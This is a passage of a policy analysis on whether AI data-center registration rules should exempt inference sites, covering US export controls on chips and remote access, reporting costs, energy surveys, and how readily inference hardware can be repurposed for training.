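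The limits on where companies could put their chips were also based on capacity alone, regardless of whether the chips were used for training or inference. A validated US company could install no more than half of its total AI computing power outside the United States. A validated company from another listed country could put no more than 25% outside the listed countries, and no more than 7% in any one unlisted country.

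The bureau would have needed other evidence to enforce the restriction on training. Validated companies had to monitor their own compliance, tell the bureau if they failed to meet a requirement, and keep records for five years. They also had to log usage, including customers' use of fine-tuning tools, and cooperate with audits. A company that broke the rules could lose its validated status or its allocation of chips.

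This arrangement avoided most of the difficulties in defining an inference-dominated data center. A company with both kinds of workload reported all its chips and needed permission only for a particular kind of training run. It did not need to calculate inference's share of its annual computing, choose whether to measure that share in accelerator-hours or operations, or worry about a cut-off. Someone still had to distinguish training from inference, but only when checking for that kind of run, and misclassifying small jobs would rarely have mattered. The main lesson for legislators is that a rule can leave inference unrestricted and still require inference sites to register.

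The lesson from the guidelines applies only partly to domestic registration, for two reasons. First, validated companies accepted the reporting duties in return for easier access to chips, whereas the owner of a domestic data center would get nothing comparable from registering. Second, the guidelines restricted inference more than paragraph 7 suggests. A company must store a model's weights at a site to run it there, and paragraph 8 limited where the weights of advanced models could go. Outside the listed countries, only facilities owned or operated by companies from those countries could hold them. A Brazilian company with its own data center in Brazil could have rented out chips for inference on models that paragraph 8 did not cover, but it could not have stored an advanced model there.

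The guidelines also provide no evidence of how well the separation works in practice, because the government never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. The bureau announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but the guidelines were still in the published regulations in August 2026, and the formal rescission came in November. The bureau's summary of the rescission does not mention the guidelines by name, so their formal status is uncertain. But *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the bureau removed the export category for model weights. Paragraphs 7 and 8 of the guidelines use that category to define an advanced model, so even if the text survives, its restriction on training no longer specifies which models it covers.

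### Licensing both uses but exempting recommenders

The rule that rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule also introduced a control on renting computing power that applies to both training and running models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to export advanced chips, or transfer them within a country, when the exporter knows that a data center will use them to supply a significant amount of computing power to companies from Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, including China. This covers companies that have their headquarters in one of those places or whose ultimate parent does.

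This control is an export licensing requirement, not a registration requirement. The bureau decides each application case by case and can refuse it. A data center that supplies no companies from the listed countries does not have to get a license or report its existence under this control, however many chips it has.

Until November, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced US chips without a license could rent them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export controls, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule narrows that position. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the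 aim is to bring controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. This helps explain why the rule has no general exemption for inference, since an exporter needs a license to ship advanced chips to a Chinese company whether the buyer plans to train models or only to run them.

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the US export-control measure of a chip's power, and it equals the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. At the H100's dense 16-bit speed, the threshold in chips is

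12,000,000 ÷ (989 × 16) ≈ 760 H100s.

TPP is the same at 8 bits as at 16, because the speed doubles when the bit length halves, so it avoids the 2024 proposal's ambiguity about bit length.

The 2024 proposal's threshold was about 130 times as high as the export rule's, but it counted all the computing power in a cluster. The export rule counts only what a data center supplies to companies from the listed countries, so a site with 200,000 H100s could rent 500 of them to a Chinese company without reaching the rule's threshold. According to Morrison Foerster, the bureau adds up the power supplied from several sites if they are "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. This solves part of the problem of choosing a unit. To assemble 100,000 H100s without any supplier needing a license, a company from a listed country would have to rent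 from more than 130 sites with no such links.

The threshold is very low for a rule about frontier training. At 40% utilization, 760 H100s perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days and would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. They could still train a useful model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 with about 2.8 million chip-hours on a variant of the H100 that has the same arithmetic speed. 760 H100s would supply that many hours in about five months. They could also support a sizable service. Running a model with 100 billion active parameters at 10% utilization, they would generate about 375,000 tokens per second, or about 65 million 500-token answers a day.

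The bureau's explanation of the rule's purpose is not quite consistent. In its summary, it writes that the restrictions will undermine companies' ability to train advanced models, without mentioning running them. In the background section, it refers to computing power that can be used for "training or running of advanced SI models". ("SI", for "Super Intelligence", is the administration's official term for AI.) It adds that such models could support the development of weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation, all of which involve running a finished model. The operative test depends on how much computing power is supplied, not on whether the customer is training, so a data center that uses 1,000 H100s only to serve a Chinese company's chatbot is above the threshold.

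The rule exempts one kind of workload from the license requirement: "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online retailers and social media companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security says only that "these functions do not pose the same national security threat". That is plausible, since a system that ranks products or videos cannot write malicious software or help to design a weapon. But here the bureau judges the chips by their present use, while elsewhere in the same notice it justifies the control by what the computing power could be used for.

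The exemption depends on the software's purpose, not on whether the chips are used for training or inference. On a natural reading, it covers a Chinese retailer that rents 2,000 H100s to recommend products, even while the retailer is retraining its system. A Chinese developer that rents the same number to serve a language model with fixed weights does no training, but its supplier needs a license. A register that copied this approach would exempt some sites that regularly train models and include some that only run them.

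It would also leave them with a problem of evidence. The rule requires data centers to investigate who owns and controls their customers, which company records often show. Whether a customer is running a recommender depends on its software, which the customer can change without moving any chips. The category may also become less distinct if companies start using general language models to interpret posts and searches before ranking the results.

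The exemption drew little early public comment. Stan (2026) reported it in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* without comment from supporters or critics. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, praised the rule as an important step in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) but did not mention recommenders. Morrison Foerster encouraged companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on the method of adding up linked sites. The bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, so formal objections to the exemption may still come from either direction.

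The rule also applies if a data center begins to supply companies from the listed countries above the threshold after it has received its chips. The owner, the operator or another party making the transfer must then obtain a license, and Morrison Foerster notes that this includes parties that had no part in the original export. Data centers that were already supplying such companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions", which would be a serious threat to a business that depends on buying new chips.

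These provisions mainly cover a change of customer, which appears in contracts and invoices. A change of workload is harder to notice. If the retailer in the example switched its 2,000 chips from recommendations to a language model, the reason for the exemption would no longer apply and the data center would presumably need a license, but the retailer's name, contract and monthly bill could all stay the same.

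The rule also exempts some chip exports from licensing if they are reported. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted. Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt, provided that whoever exports or transfers the chips files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. A US cloud company can therefore install chips in Singapore without a license, and the bureau will still learn that they are there.

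## What registering inference sites would cost and yield

The last premise of the case for exemption is that, for inference sites, the burdens of registration outweigh the value of the information. Reports like those that US cloud companies must arrange for chips in Singapore take time to prepare and read. Owners must also keep their capacity figures current and disclose some of their plans. A government list of sites may attract spies, and a light registration requirement may lead to heavier ones.

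### The 2024 estimate and the industry's objections

In its 2024 Federal Register proposal, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that zero to 15 companies would exceed its thresholds for models and clusters. It expected them to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the proposed survey. With 15 companies, that averages 333 hours each, or about two months of one person's work.

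The notification was only an email, so most of those hours would presumably have gone into answering the follow-up questions about training, weights and safety tests. A company had 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. 333 hours is probably too high for a company that only serves models, since few of the questions would have applied to it.

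The bureau was less clear about how long an owner would have to keep reporting. Under the proposed text, a company that bought 100,000 H100s and added nothing would apparently file one notice, then send seven quarterly emails confirming that it had no new activity. But in explaining the proposal, the bureau said a company would have to report quarterly for as long as it met the reporting requirements, which could mean for as long as it owned the cluster.

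The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, objected that 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) surveyed its members and also concluded that the figure was too low. It said many teams would have to contribute, including those that manage hardware, build models, test them and forecast customers' demand for computing, along with each team's lawyers. Neither group offered its own estimate. An inference site would need the hardware managers, forecasters and lawyers, but not the teams that build and test models.

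Both groups mainly wanted less frequent filing. CCIA asked for reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions, while the Chamber asked for annual reports. CCIA also proposed letting an owner with no changes just confirm that a cluster was still operating, and the Chamber asked whether owners would have to report the same cluster more than once.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, submitted one response through its Center for Data Innovation. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* objected to computing power as a measure of a model's risk and recommended thresholds based on performance. It also warned that open-source projects, which often have no clear owner, would struggle to comply. But it supported collecting data on the industry in principle, and it described the clusters in the rule as "capable of running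 these models". The Center evidently did not think the rule was limited to clusters being used for training.

None of these groups asked for an inference exemption. CCIA came closest when it called the definition of training unclear and asked for a list of activities that companies would not have to report. It did not ask for inference to be on that list, and the threshold for clusters would have applied even if inference had been on it.

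The absence of such a request is only weak evidence that registration would be a light burden for inference sites. The proposal covered at most 15 companies, and most companies with that much hardware probably trained models too. Exempting some of their sites would have reduced their burden only slightly if they still had to answer the bureau's questions about the others. A lower threshold would also cover companies that only rent out chips or serve other developers' models, and they would have more reason to ask for an exemption.

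### A survey that ignores workloads

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, is planning a much broader and lighter reporting duty. On November 27, 2026, it proposed Form EIA-872, an annual survey of every US data center designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. In its notice, the agency estimates that 1,400 respondents would spend 12,200 hours a year on the form, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). At the agency's rate of $94.94 an hour, that time would cost $1,158,268. Each response would take about 8.7 hours and cost about $830.

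The survey would cover data centers whether they train models, serve them or do no AI work. Its threshold is less than a hundredth of the power that a cluster at the 2024 threshold could draw. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling would also count as a facility, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the proposal. This is a workable way to define a single site, since shared power lines and cooling plants are easy to identify.

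The estimate of 8.7 hours is uncertain because the notice does not list the survey's questions. The pilot studies that EIA (2026) announced in March covered energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, servers and cooling. Answering questions on those topics takes different records from counting chips, and probably more of them. The notice also leaves open whether answering would be mandatory, although the agency told senators in April that it planned a mandatory survey, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

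*Information Is Power* (Maksimov, 2026), a policy paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues for a similar survey in which AI data centers would report training and inference separately. A site's power draw during training can jump or drop in less than a second, while during inference it is steadier and follows users' daily activity. Grid planners need to know about both patterns, so excluding inference sites would defeat the survey's purpose.

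### A worked example

Under a short annual duty, the owner of an inference site with 100,000 H100s files one page with the site's location, a contact, the number and type of chips, and the installed capacity. Suppose this takes eight hours, half of them for legal review. Under a heavier quarterly duty, the owner spends eight hours on each notice and another 75 hours each quarter answering the regulator's questions. That comes to 332 hours a year, close to the bureau's average of 333. The last row assumes the true hours are ten times as high, to allow for the industry's objection.

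| | One page a year | Quarterly notices and questions |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing filings | 8 hours | 32 hours |
| Answering questions | None | 300 hours |
| Yearly total | 8 hours | 332 hours |
| Cost at $94.94 an hour | $760 | $31,520 |
| Cost with ten times the hours | $7,600 | $315,200 |

At full load, the site could draw about 150 megawatts, which would cost $10,500 an hour at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The annual page costs as much as four minutes of that electricity, and the quarterly duty as much as three hours. If the quarterly duty took ten times as many hours of work, it would cost as much as 30 hours of electricity, or about a third of one percent of the yearly electricity bill.

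By contrast, a small site with 16 H100s, the threshold in one international proposal, uses less than $15,000 of electricity a year at the same price. The quarterly duty would cost more than twice as much as that electricity, and the annual page about 5% as much. A threshold that low is hard to combine with detailed questions, whatever the site is used for.

The regulator's workload depends on the same choices. Suppose officials spend one hour on a filing for every four the owner spends, and each official works 1,800 hours a year. The regulator would need fewer than two officials if 1,400 sites each filed one page, but about 65 if they all filed quarterly and answered questions. One official would be enough for 15 owners under the quarterly duty. CCIA warned that quarterly reports would require the bureau to review large amounts of information rapidly.

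The over-inclusion objection is that if inference sites pose none of the risk that registration addresses, the time their owners spend on it does nothing to reduce that risk. But under the short duty, that time costs $760 a year for a site with 100,000 chips, and a small benefit would justify it. The objection is stronger against quarterly questions about training that the site does not do.

The cost objection would be far stronger against licensing. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a 30-day wait for permission would cost the owner of 100,000 chips $144 million in lost rent. A sound argument against making inference sites wait for a license may therefore not show that they should be exempt from filing a one-page registration.

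To claim an exemption, an owner would also have to record how much of the site's computation was inference, using the law's measure and period, and be ready to prove it. If that took only three hours a quarter, it would take 12 hours a year, more than the eight hours for the annual page. The owner would also have to hand over a record of how it uses its chips, which is more revealing than a count of them.

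### Costs that do not appear in the hours

Outside researchers can already see much of what a basic register would contain. A government register would add exact figures, sites that researchers had missed and, depending on the questions, security details. The bureau acknowledged that the answers to its 2024 questions would be "extremely sensitive". The Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing them unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defense.

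But legal confidentiality does not prevent theft. The bureau proposed receiving notifications by email, and CCIA asked for a more secure method and a description of how the government would protect the data. The simplest protection for an inference site is to collect less information. A regulator can record where a site is and how many chips it has without asking which models are on it or how the owner protects them.

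Exempting inference sites could even make a stolen list more useful to a spy, because the list would include only sites that do substantial training, which are the most likely to hold unreleased weights. A list of all large sites would not show which ones train new models.

Disclosing commercial plans is a more serious concern for companies that serve models. For a cloud company, the six-month plans that the 2024 proposal would require are close to a forecast of its customers' demand, which is why the Chamber's list included forecasting teams. Maksimov notes that few companies publish comprehensive figures for their data centers' electricity use because they regard the details as proprietary, and suggests that the government release only anonymized totals. This would keep most of the information from competitors, though a total for a region with one very large site would still reveal that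 site's figures. A register could avoid the problem by covering only chips already installed, but the government would then get less warning.

Annual figures for installed chips also go out of date. Epoch AI's projection for the Google site in Nebraska implies that it will add about 100,000 H100-equivalents a quarter if growth is even. By the next annual filing, the registered figure could be 400,000 too low. Quarterly updates would cut the error to about 100,000. Updating only this number should take far less time than the full quarterly duty in the example.

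Owners may also fear what comes after registration. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, or NERC (2026), which writes reliability standards for the power grid, has proposed registering computing sites of 50 megawatts or more that connect to the grid at 100 kilovolts or more. Fifty megawatts is enough to power about 33,000 H100s. The definition covers AI "training, deployment, and delivery". An earlier draft started at 20 megawatts and 60 kilovolts, according to *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. After a round of comments, NERC narrowed the coverage by raising both thresholds, but it did not exempt any type of workload.

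NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) presents this kind of registration as a first step: "After registration, Reliability Standards apply." In July, FERC (2026), the federal energy regulator, ordered NERC to file standards for computing loads by December 31. *Could Data Centers Become the Next NERC-Regulated Entities?* (2026), by the law firm Nelson Mullins, explains that data centers that have to register could then also face audits and enforcement.

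Owners who suspect that a one-page form will lead to further requirements can fairly cite this example. But NERC set up registration to apply standards, so the case does not show that light registers tend to grow. The 2024 proposal, by contrast, lapsed. An exemption would also give limited protection, because a later legislature could regulate inference sites with or without a list of them. A list would make that quicker, though, so owners who expect bad rules have reason to value the delay an exemption would cause.

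### What a complete register adds

A register that includes inference sites can give national totals for energy use and installed capacity. The EIA says that no existing source comprehensively measures how much energy data centers use, and companies' voluntary reports do not fill the gap. Maksimov cites a 2024 study of 13 major operators in which only Google disclosed the electricity use of its AI hardware. For a regulator concerned with training, installed capacity is the more important total because it sets an upper limit on how much training the country's large sites could do.

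An exemption would make this total smaller and harder to interpret. Suppose a country has 20 sites with 100,000 H100s each and half are exempt, so the register lists 1 million chips. If two of the exempt sites lose their exemption the next year, the registered total rises by 20%, although nobody has installed a chip. Since inference may account for about half of a large developer's computing, changes like this could easily hide the real trend in installed capacity.

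Officials could also use a complete list to check for missing sites. If satellite images show an unregistered data center with 200,000 chips, its owner has probably broken the law. If the law exempted data centers that mainly run AI models, the site might be exempt, and officials would have to investigate to find out. Officials could compare registered chips with sales figures to see how many are unaccounted for. Some of the missing chips would be in sites below the threshold, but an exemption would add those in exempt sites, which could be a much larger number.

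A baseline of this kind would help officials notice that a site had doubled in size, but not that its owner had switched from running models to training them. A two-month training run could also begin and end between annual filings.

Contact details are the cheapest item to collect and can be valuable in an emergency. Maksimov describes an incident in which voltage fluctuations in Virginia caused 60 data centers to disconnect from the grid and switch to their own generators, and grid operators had to cut power-plant output urgently to prevent wider outages. She adds that investigators of such events struggle to get information from customers that are not registered. A regulator trying to trace stolen model weights, or to trace a customer who had rented chips under a false name, would also need to reach someone at the right site quickly. Officials can easily find the largest cloud companies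 without a register, so it would mostly help them reach smaller and newer owners.

The planned energy survey would supply part of this without a new register. It would give a national total in units of energy or power, which officials could convert only roughly into chips. But federal law restricts the survey data to statistical purposes, so the agency would publish only aggregate results, and another regulator could not use individual answers to look for missing sites or as a list of emergency contacts. A supporter of exemption can reasonably argue that the survey makes a second national total less valuable, but the survey would not serve the other two uses.

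### Information that nobody uses

A skeptic may reply that these uses are hypothetical, and that information nobody uses is not worth collecting even at only $760 per site. The EIA applies a version of this test to its own forms. When EIA (2025) proposed renewing its electric power surveys, it also proposed dropping Form EIA-63B, on which companies reported shipments of solar modules. The data's value no longer exceeded the burden of collecting it, according to *Federal Energy Agency Extends Its Electricity Data Paperwork*, a summary by PRIA, a service that tracks federal rules.

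The reply is good against vague claims that more information is always better, including the Center for Data Innovation's remark that "knowledge is power". It is less persuasive about emergency contacts, which are useful because they are collected before anyone needs them. A fair test of each question is whether officials can name a decision that the answer could change. For example, an unexplained gap between chip sales and registered chips could lead them to open an investigation, if someone is assigned to compare the two. If nobody is, the legislature should either fund that work or drop the question.

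Applying the test to the 2024 questionnaire would remove most of the burden on inference sites. An owner that develops no models has no training plans or safety tests to describe, so officials would learn little by asking about them every quarter. They would still learn something from the site's location, its chip count and a contact's name.

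## How easily inference capacity can be turned to training

The owner of a large inference site can truthfully report that it trains nothing, then start a training run the following week. The second premise of the case for exemption is that a data center used mainly for inference could not train a dangerous new model. Whether that is right depends on how easily the owner can repurpose the chips, that is, move some or all of them from inference to training, even if only for some hours of the day.

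### What training needs

A site that serves users with general-purpose chips such as H100s already has hardware that can do the calculations training requires. NVIDIA's newer Rubin chips also handle both training and inference, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference* (2026).

Training takes much more memory per parameter. To serve a model, the chips must hold its weights, at one or two bytes each, and a cache of the conversations in progress. To train it, they must also hold a gradient for every weight, which records how the weight should change, and the optimizer states, which are running averages that steady those changes. A common recipe takes 16 bytes per parameter in all. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, according to *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025), so training it this way would take

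671 billion × 16 bytes ≈ 10.7 terabytes.

That would fill the memory of 134 H100s, whereas the weights alone, stored at one byte each, fit on nine. But a large site has thousands of chips and can divide the data among them. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how DeepSeek generates text with this model on groups of 144 H800s. Each group has 11.5 terabytes of memory. Training also produces intermediate results that need space, so a real run would use more chips, but the owner would not have to buy any memory.

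Of the things training needs, an inference data center is most likely to lack fast links between servers. Training software usually runs many copies of the model on different data, and the copies must combine their gradients before each update. Suppose 10,000 H100s train a model with 100 billion parameters, each copy occupies 16 servers of eight chips, and each update uses 16 million tokens. At 40% utilization, the computation for one update takes 2.4 seconds. Each server must also send about 25 gigabytes of gradients. If every chip has its own 400-gigabit link, as is usual in training clusters, sending them takes about 0.06 seconds. With one 200-gigabit link per server, it takes a second. With an ordinary 25-gigabit link, it takes eight seconds, and the chips spend most of their time waiting.

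Whether an inference site has fast links between its servers depends partly on the models it serves. A model that fits in one server doesn't need them. DeepSeek spreads each model over many servers, so it joins them with 400-gigabit InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers. A group of 144 well-connected chips is still not a frontier training cluster, and the owner might need more switches to join such groups together. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) describes a new network protocol that the company developed with five partners because frontier training depends on moving data between GPUs quickly and reliably.

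Adding a network of this kind after a data center is built would be expensive. Yuan and Long price a server with eight H100s at $350,000, or about $4.4 billion for 100,000 chips. If a training network cost a tenth as much as the servers, the owner would pay about $440 million. Ordering and installing the switches and cables would probably take months. An owner who expected to train models later could avoid that delay by paying for the network at the start.

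Storage is a smaller problem. At four bytes per token, V3's 14.8 trillion tokens of training data would take up about 60 terabytes. A checkpoint, the snapshot from which a run can restart, would take up about eight terabytes. Video data would need far more. DeepSeek uses the same file system to load training data, save checkpoints and look up cached conversations during inference, according to its *open infra index* (2025).

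It is harder to judge whether a site's power equipment could support training. Chips in a training run calculate and wait in step, which causes the sudden swings in power draw that concern grid planners. At a site that draws up to 150 megawatts, the swings could reach tens of megawatts, and electrical equipment chosen for the steadier load of inference might not handle them. An owner can smooth the swings by installing batteries or by having the chips do pointless arithmetic during the pauses. The second method wastes electricity but needs only software.

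DeepSeek has published much of the software that training needs. Its communication library and matrix multiplication code work for both training and inference, and it has released a method for scheduling training across many chips. A company that has only served other developers' models would still need engineers who can keep a large training run going, and hiring them quickly might be harder than getting the equipment.

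Friar (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, writes in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that frontier training and high-volume inference have different requirements for chips, software, networks, power and latency. This is good evidence that a site designed for one will be less efficient at the other, but much weaker evidence that it cannot do the other at all.

### Fleets that do both

DeepSeek has described moving chips between inference and training every day. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the company's early 2025 account of its inference system. DeepSeek ran inference on all its nodes (servers with eight H800 chips each) during the day, when demand peaked. At night it ran inference on fewer nodes and used the rest for research and training. In the 24 hours to noon on February 28, 2025, inference occupied 278 nodes at its peak and 226.75 on average.

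The difference is 51.25 nodes, or 410 chips, which is 18% of the peak and adds up to 9,840 chip-hours a day. At that rate, DeepSeek would take about 285 days to free the 2.8 million chip-hours it reported for training V3. However, one day is a small sample, and the company did not disclose how it split the freed time between training and other research. The fleet was also small, peaking at about 2% of the capacity threshold in the 2024 proposal.

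Companies were training models on idle inference chips before chatbots became popular. *Aryl* (2022) describes a scheduler that lent inference servers to training jobs when demand fell before dawn, even though the company used different chips for inference and training. *EasyScale* (2022) describes a cluster of more than 3,000 GPUs previously used only for inference and development. On one day in late 2021, training jobs used an average of 459 idle GPUs there and gave them back within seconds when users needed them. The cluster interrupted training jobs 362 times that day, and no job failed.

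Large cloud companies now advertise this flexibility. Microsoft (2025), promoting its fleet to investors, said it was building a "fungible fleet" for every stage from initial training to inference. Asked how OpenAI divides its computing, Peter Hoeschele, who runs the company's Stargate data center team, said, "Let's stop talking about training versus inference." According to The Information's *OpenAI Executive Explains the Insatiable Appetite For AI Chips*, he said the company's models are now in an almost constant cycle of sampling and training. Neither Microsoft's remark nor Hoeschele's includes numbers.

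Some evidence suggests that companies do not easily move chips between inference and training. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers in Hong Kong and at Alibaba, reports that many AI organizations keep separate clusters for training and serving, run by different teams and sometimes in different data centers. A reader's comment on the newsletter ChinaTalk says that research teams at top labs get a fixed allowance of computing and keep it fully busy, so chips do not move freely between research and serving customers. The comment is anonymous and therefore weak evidence, but it is consistent with *ROSE*. However, both sources describe how companies choose to organize their chips, which companies can change.

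Most serving fleets probably have spare chips for at least part of the day, because owners buy enough for the busiest periods. In a 24-hour Microsoft trace examined by Gao and colleagues, the busiest minute had 1.7 times the average number of requests. A fleet sized for that minute would have 41% of its capacity unused on average, more than twice DeepSeek's gap. When the researchers replayed another company's traffic on eight H800s, the chips' computing units were busy only 18.9% of the time. Eight chips are too few to represent a large service, which can pool requests from many more users.

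*ModelLess* (Shi, Wu et al., 2026), a larger study from the Chinese company Ant Group, examined about 4,000 H20s, a weaker NVIDIA chip made for China, that served little-used models. About 3,000 of the chips had no real traffic during the two-week study, and the company kept them running for later tests or in case it had to return to an older version. The company could have lent up to 38% of the time on 1,100 chips that did have traffic to other work. *ModelLess* describes this figure as an idealized upper bound, and the study covered only services with few users.

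This idle time is fragmented. If Ant Group lent out a chip after one minute without a request, half of the idle windows would last about a minute or less, and returning users would interrupt the borrowed work on each chip about 99 times a day. If it waited half an hour, 27% of the chips' time would still be free, with fewer than three interruptions per chip a day. Large training runs handle interruptions poorly because the chips depend on each other. *RLBoost* (2025) therefore keeps the updates in reinforcement learning on a fixed cluster and uses interruptible chips only to generate rollouts. Ant Group's system would also lend its chips for rollouts. A serving site that generates rollouts when demand is low is already contributing to training.

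### Training at night

A fleet large enough to meet the 2024 threshold could do a great deal of training at night without giving up its main business. Suppose its capacity is 10²⁰ operations per second, and that for eight hours every night (28,800 seconds) the owner moves 30% of the chips to training. At 35% utilization, the total for a year is

10²⁰ × 0.30 × 0.35 × 28,800 × 365 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

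That is about what Ostrovsky gives for a recent frontier model. The next table varies the assumptions, always with 35% utilization.

| Chips used for training | Share of the year's accelerator-hours | Operations in a year | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for eight hours a night | 10% | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 331 nights |
| The same, losing 40 minutes a night to stopping and starting | 10% | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 361 nights |
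| 15% for eight hours a night | 5% | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 661 nights |
| 18% on average, as in DeepSeek's gap | 18% | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 179 days |
| All of them for 60 days, then none | 16% | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 33 days |

Each of these sites would use more than 80% of its accelerator-hours for inference over the year, so a yearly test with an 80% cut-off would exempt them all, including the site that stopped inference entirely for two months.

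The night-time run would take 11 months, by which time competitors may have moved on, and a developer would usually do better to rent a separate cluster. But a larger fleet would take less time. Epoch AI projects that Google's Nebraska site will have about nine times this capacity in 2028, and a serving fleet of that size could reach 10²⁶ operations in 37 nights. Developers can also combine sites. Microsoft has already linked its data centers in Atlanta and Wisconsin with a dedicated network, so spare chips in one place could add to a run in another. A less ambitious model needs much less time. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* estimates that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which the fleet in the first row could perform in ten nights.

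### Chips made for serving

If a site's chips could not train models, its owner would have to replace them before starting a training run, and it would be much safer to assume that inference sites won't be used for training. Chip designers have begun to separate the two uses. In April 2026, Google announced one version of its TPU for training and another for serving (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*).

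| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | Large-scale initial training | Serving and reasoning |
| Peak speed on 4-bit numbers, operations per second | 12.6 × 10¹⁵ | 10.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Memory | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 6.5 TB per second | 8.6 TB per second |
| Chips in one closely linked group | 9,600 | Up to 1,152 |

Google's serving chip has 80% of the arithmetic speed of its training chip, and more memory. The two differ mainly in how they are connected. Google joins about eight times as many training chips as serving chips in one group, and gives the training chips a faster network between groups, which can connect more than 134,000 of them. The training chips also get storage that is ten times faster to read than in the previous generation.

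The 8i can still be used for training. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, writes that "both chips can run various workloads". Gupta and Mugazambi list post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, among the 8i's intended uses. One group of up to 1,024 active serving chips could also train a sizable model from scratch. If the chips run half as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 4-bit numbers, a full group at 35% utilization would need about 19 days to perform as many operations as training DeepSeek-V3 required. To train a frontier model, the owner would have to combine many groups over slower links.

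OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is a better counterexample. SiliconANGLE describes it as designed only for inference, and Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that it "isn't designed for training new models", so OpenAI still depends heavily on NVIDIA and others. A data center containing only these chips would come closest to satisfying the premise, but no large one is likely to exist before 2027. OpenAI plans the first deployments for the end of 2026, according to its *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), and Axios expects only a limited number of systems by then.

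It is also unclear how firm the limit is. A chip not designed for training may still be able to do it slowly, because calculating gradients, like inference, is mostly matrix multiplication. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tested Jalapeño with OpenAI's engineers, calls it a generalized inference chip that can run all sorts of models, and reports that OpenAI got it to run the video game Doom. Someone would have to write the training software, but AI is making that easier. OpenAI used its coding agent to adapt three models to the chip within two months, and for selected parts of one model, the agent's code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than the engineers' code. The chip's memory and links could still make large-scale training impractical. Even if the chip is never used to calculate gradients, it can generate rollouts for a cluster that calculates them.

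Small sites without fast links are another counterexample. Yuan and Long mention company servers, telephone exchanges and single-customer machines that need to run large models for relatively few users. A site with 16 H100s would need about 500 years to perform 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilization, so it cannot train a frontier model. But it needs an exemption only if legislators choose a very low threshold, since a high one would not cover it.

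Slow links matter less in reinforcement learning, so they are a poor reason to exempt larger sites. Gao and colleagues built a system that generates rollouts on serving chips while those chips continue to answer users. The training cluster must send new weights to the serving site after each update, which can take more than two minutes for a large model even on fast links. But an update changes fewer than 5% of the weights, so the system sends only the changes, which takes less than 20 seconds over a 20-gigabit connection. In tests with up to 64 serving chips, training ran 1.3 to 3.3 times faster than on a fixed cluster, and the system always met its response-time targets for users. The models were small, at 8 and 32 billion parameters, and the method has not yet been shown to work at the scale of a frontier run.

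### The H20 as a test

NVIDIA's H20 is a useful test of whether inference sites can be reliably identified by their hardware. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 15% of the H100's rate, but it can read about 4 terabytes per second from memory, compared with the H100's 3.35. Because memory speed usually limits how fast a chip generates text, 100,000 H20s could serve roughly as many users as 100,000 H100s, or slightly more.

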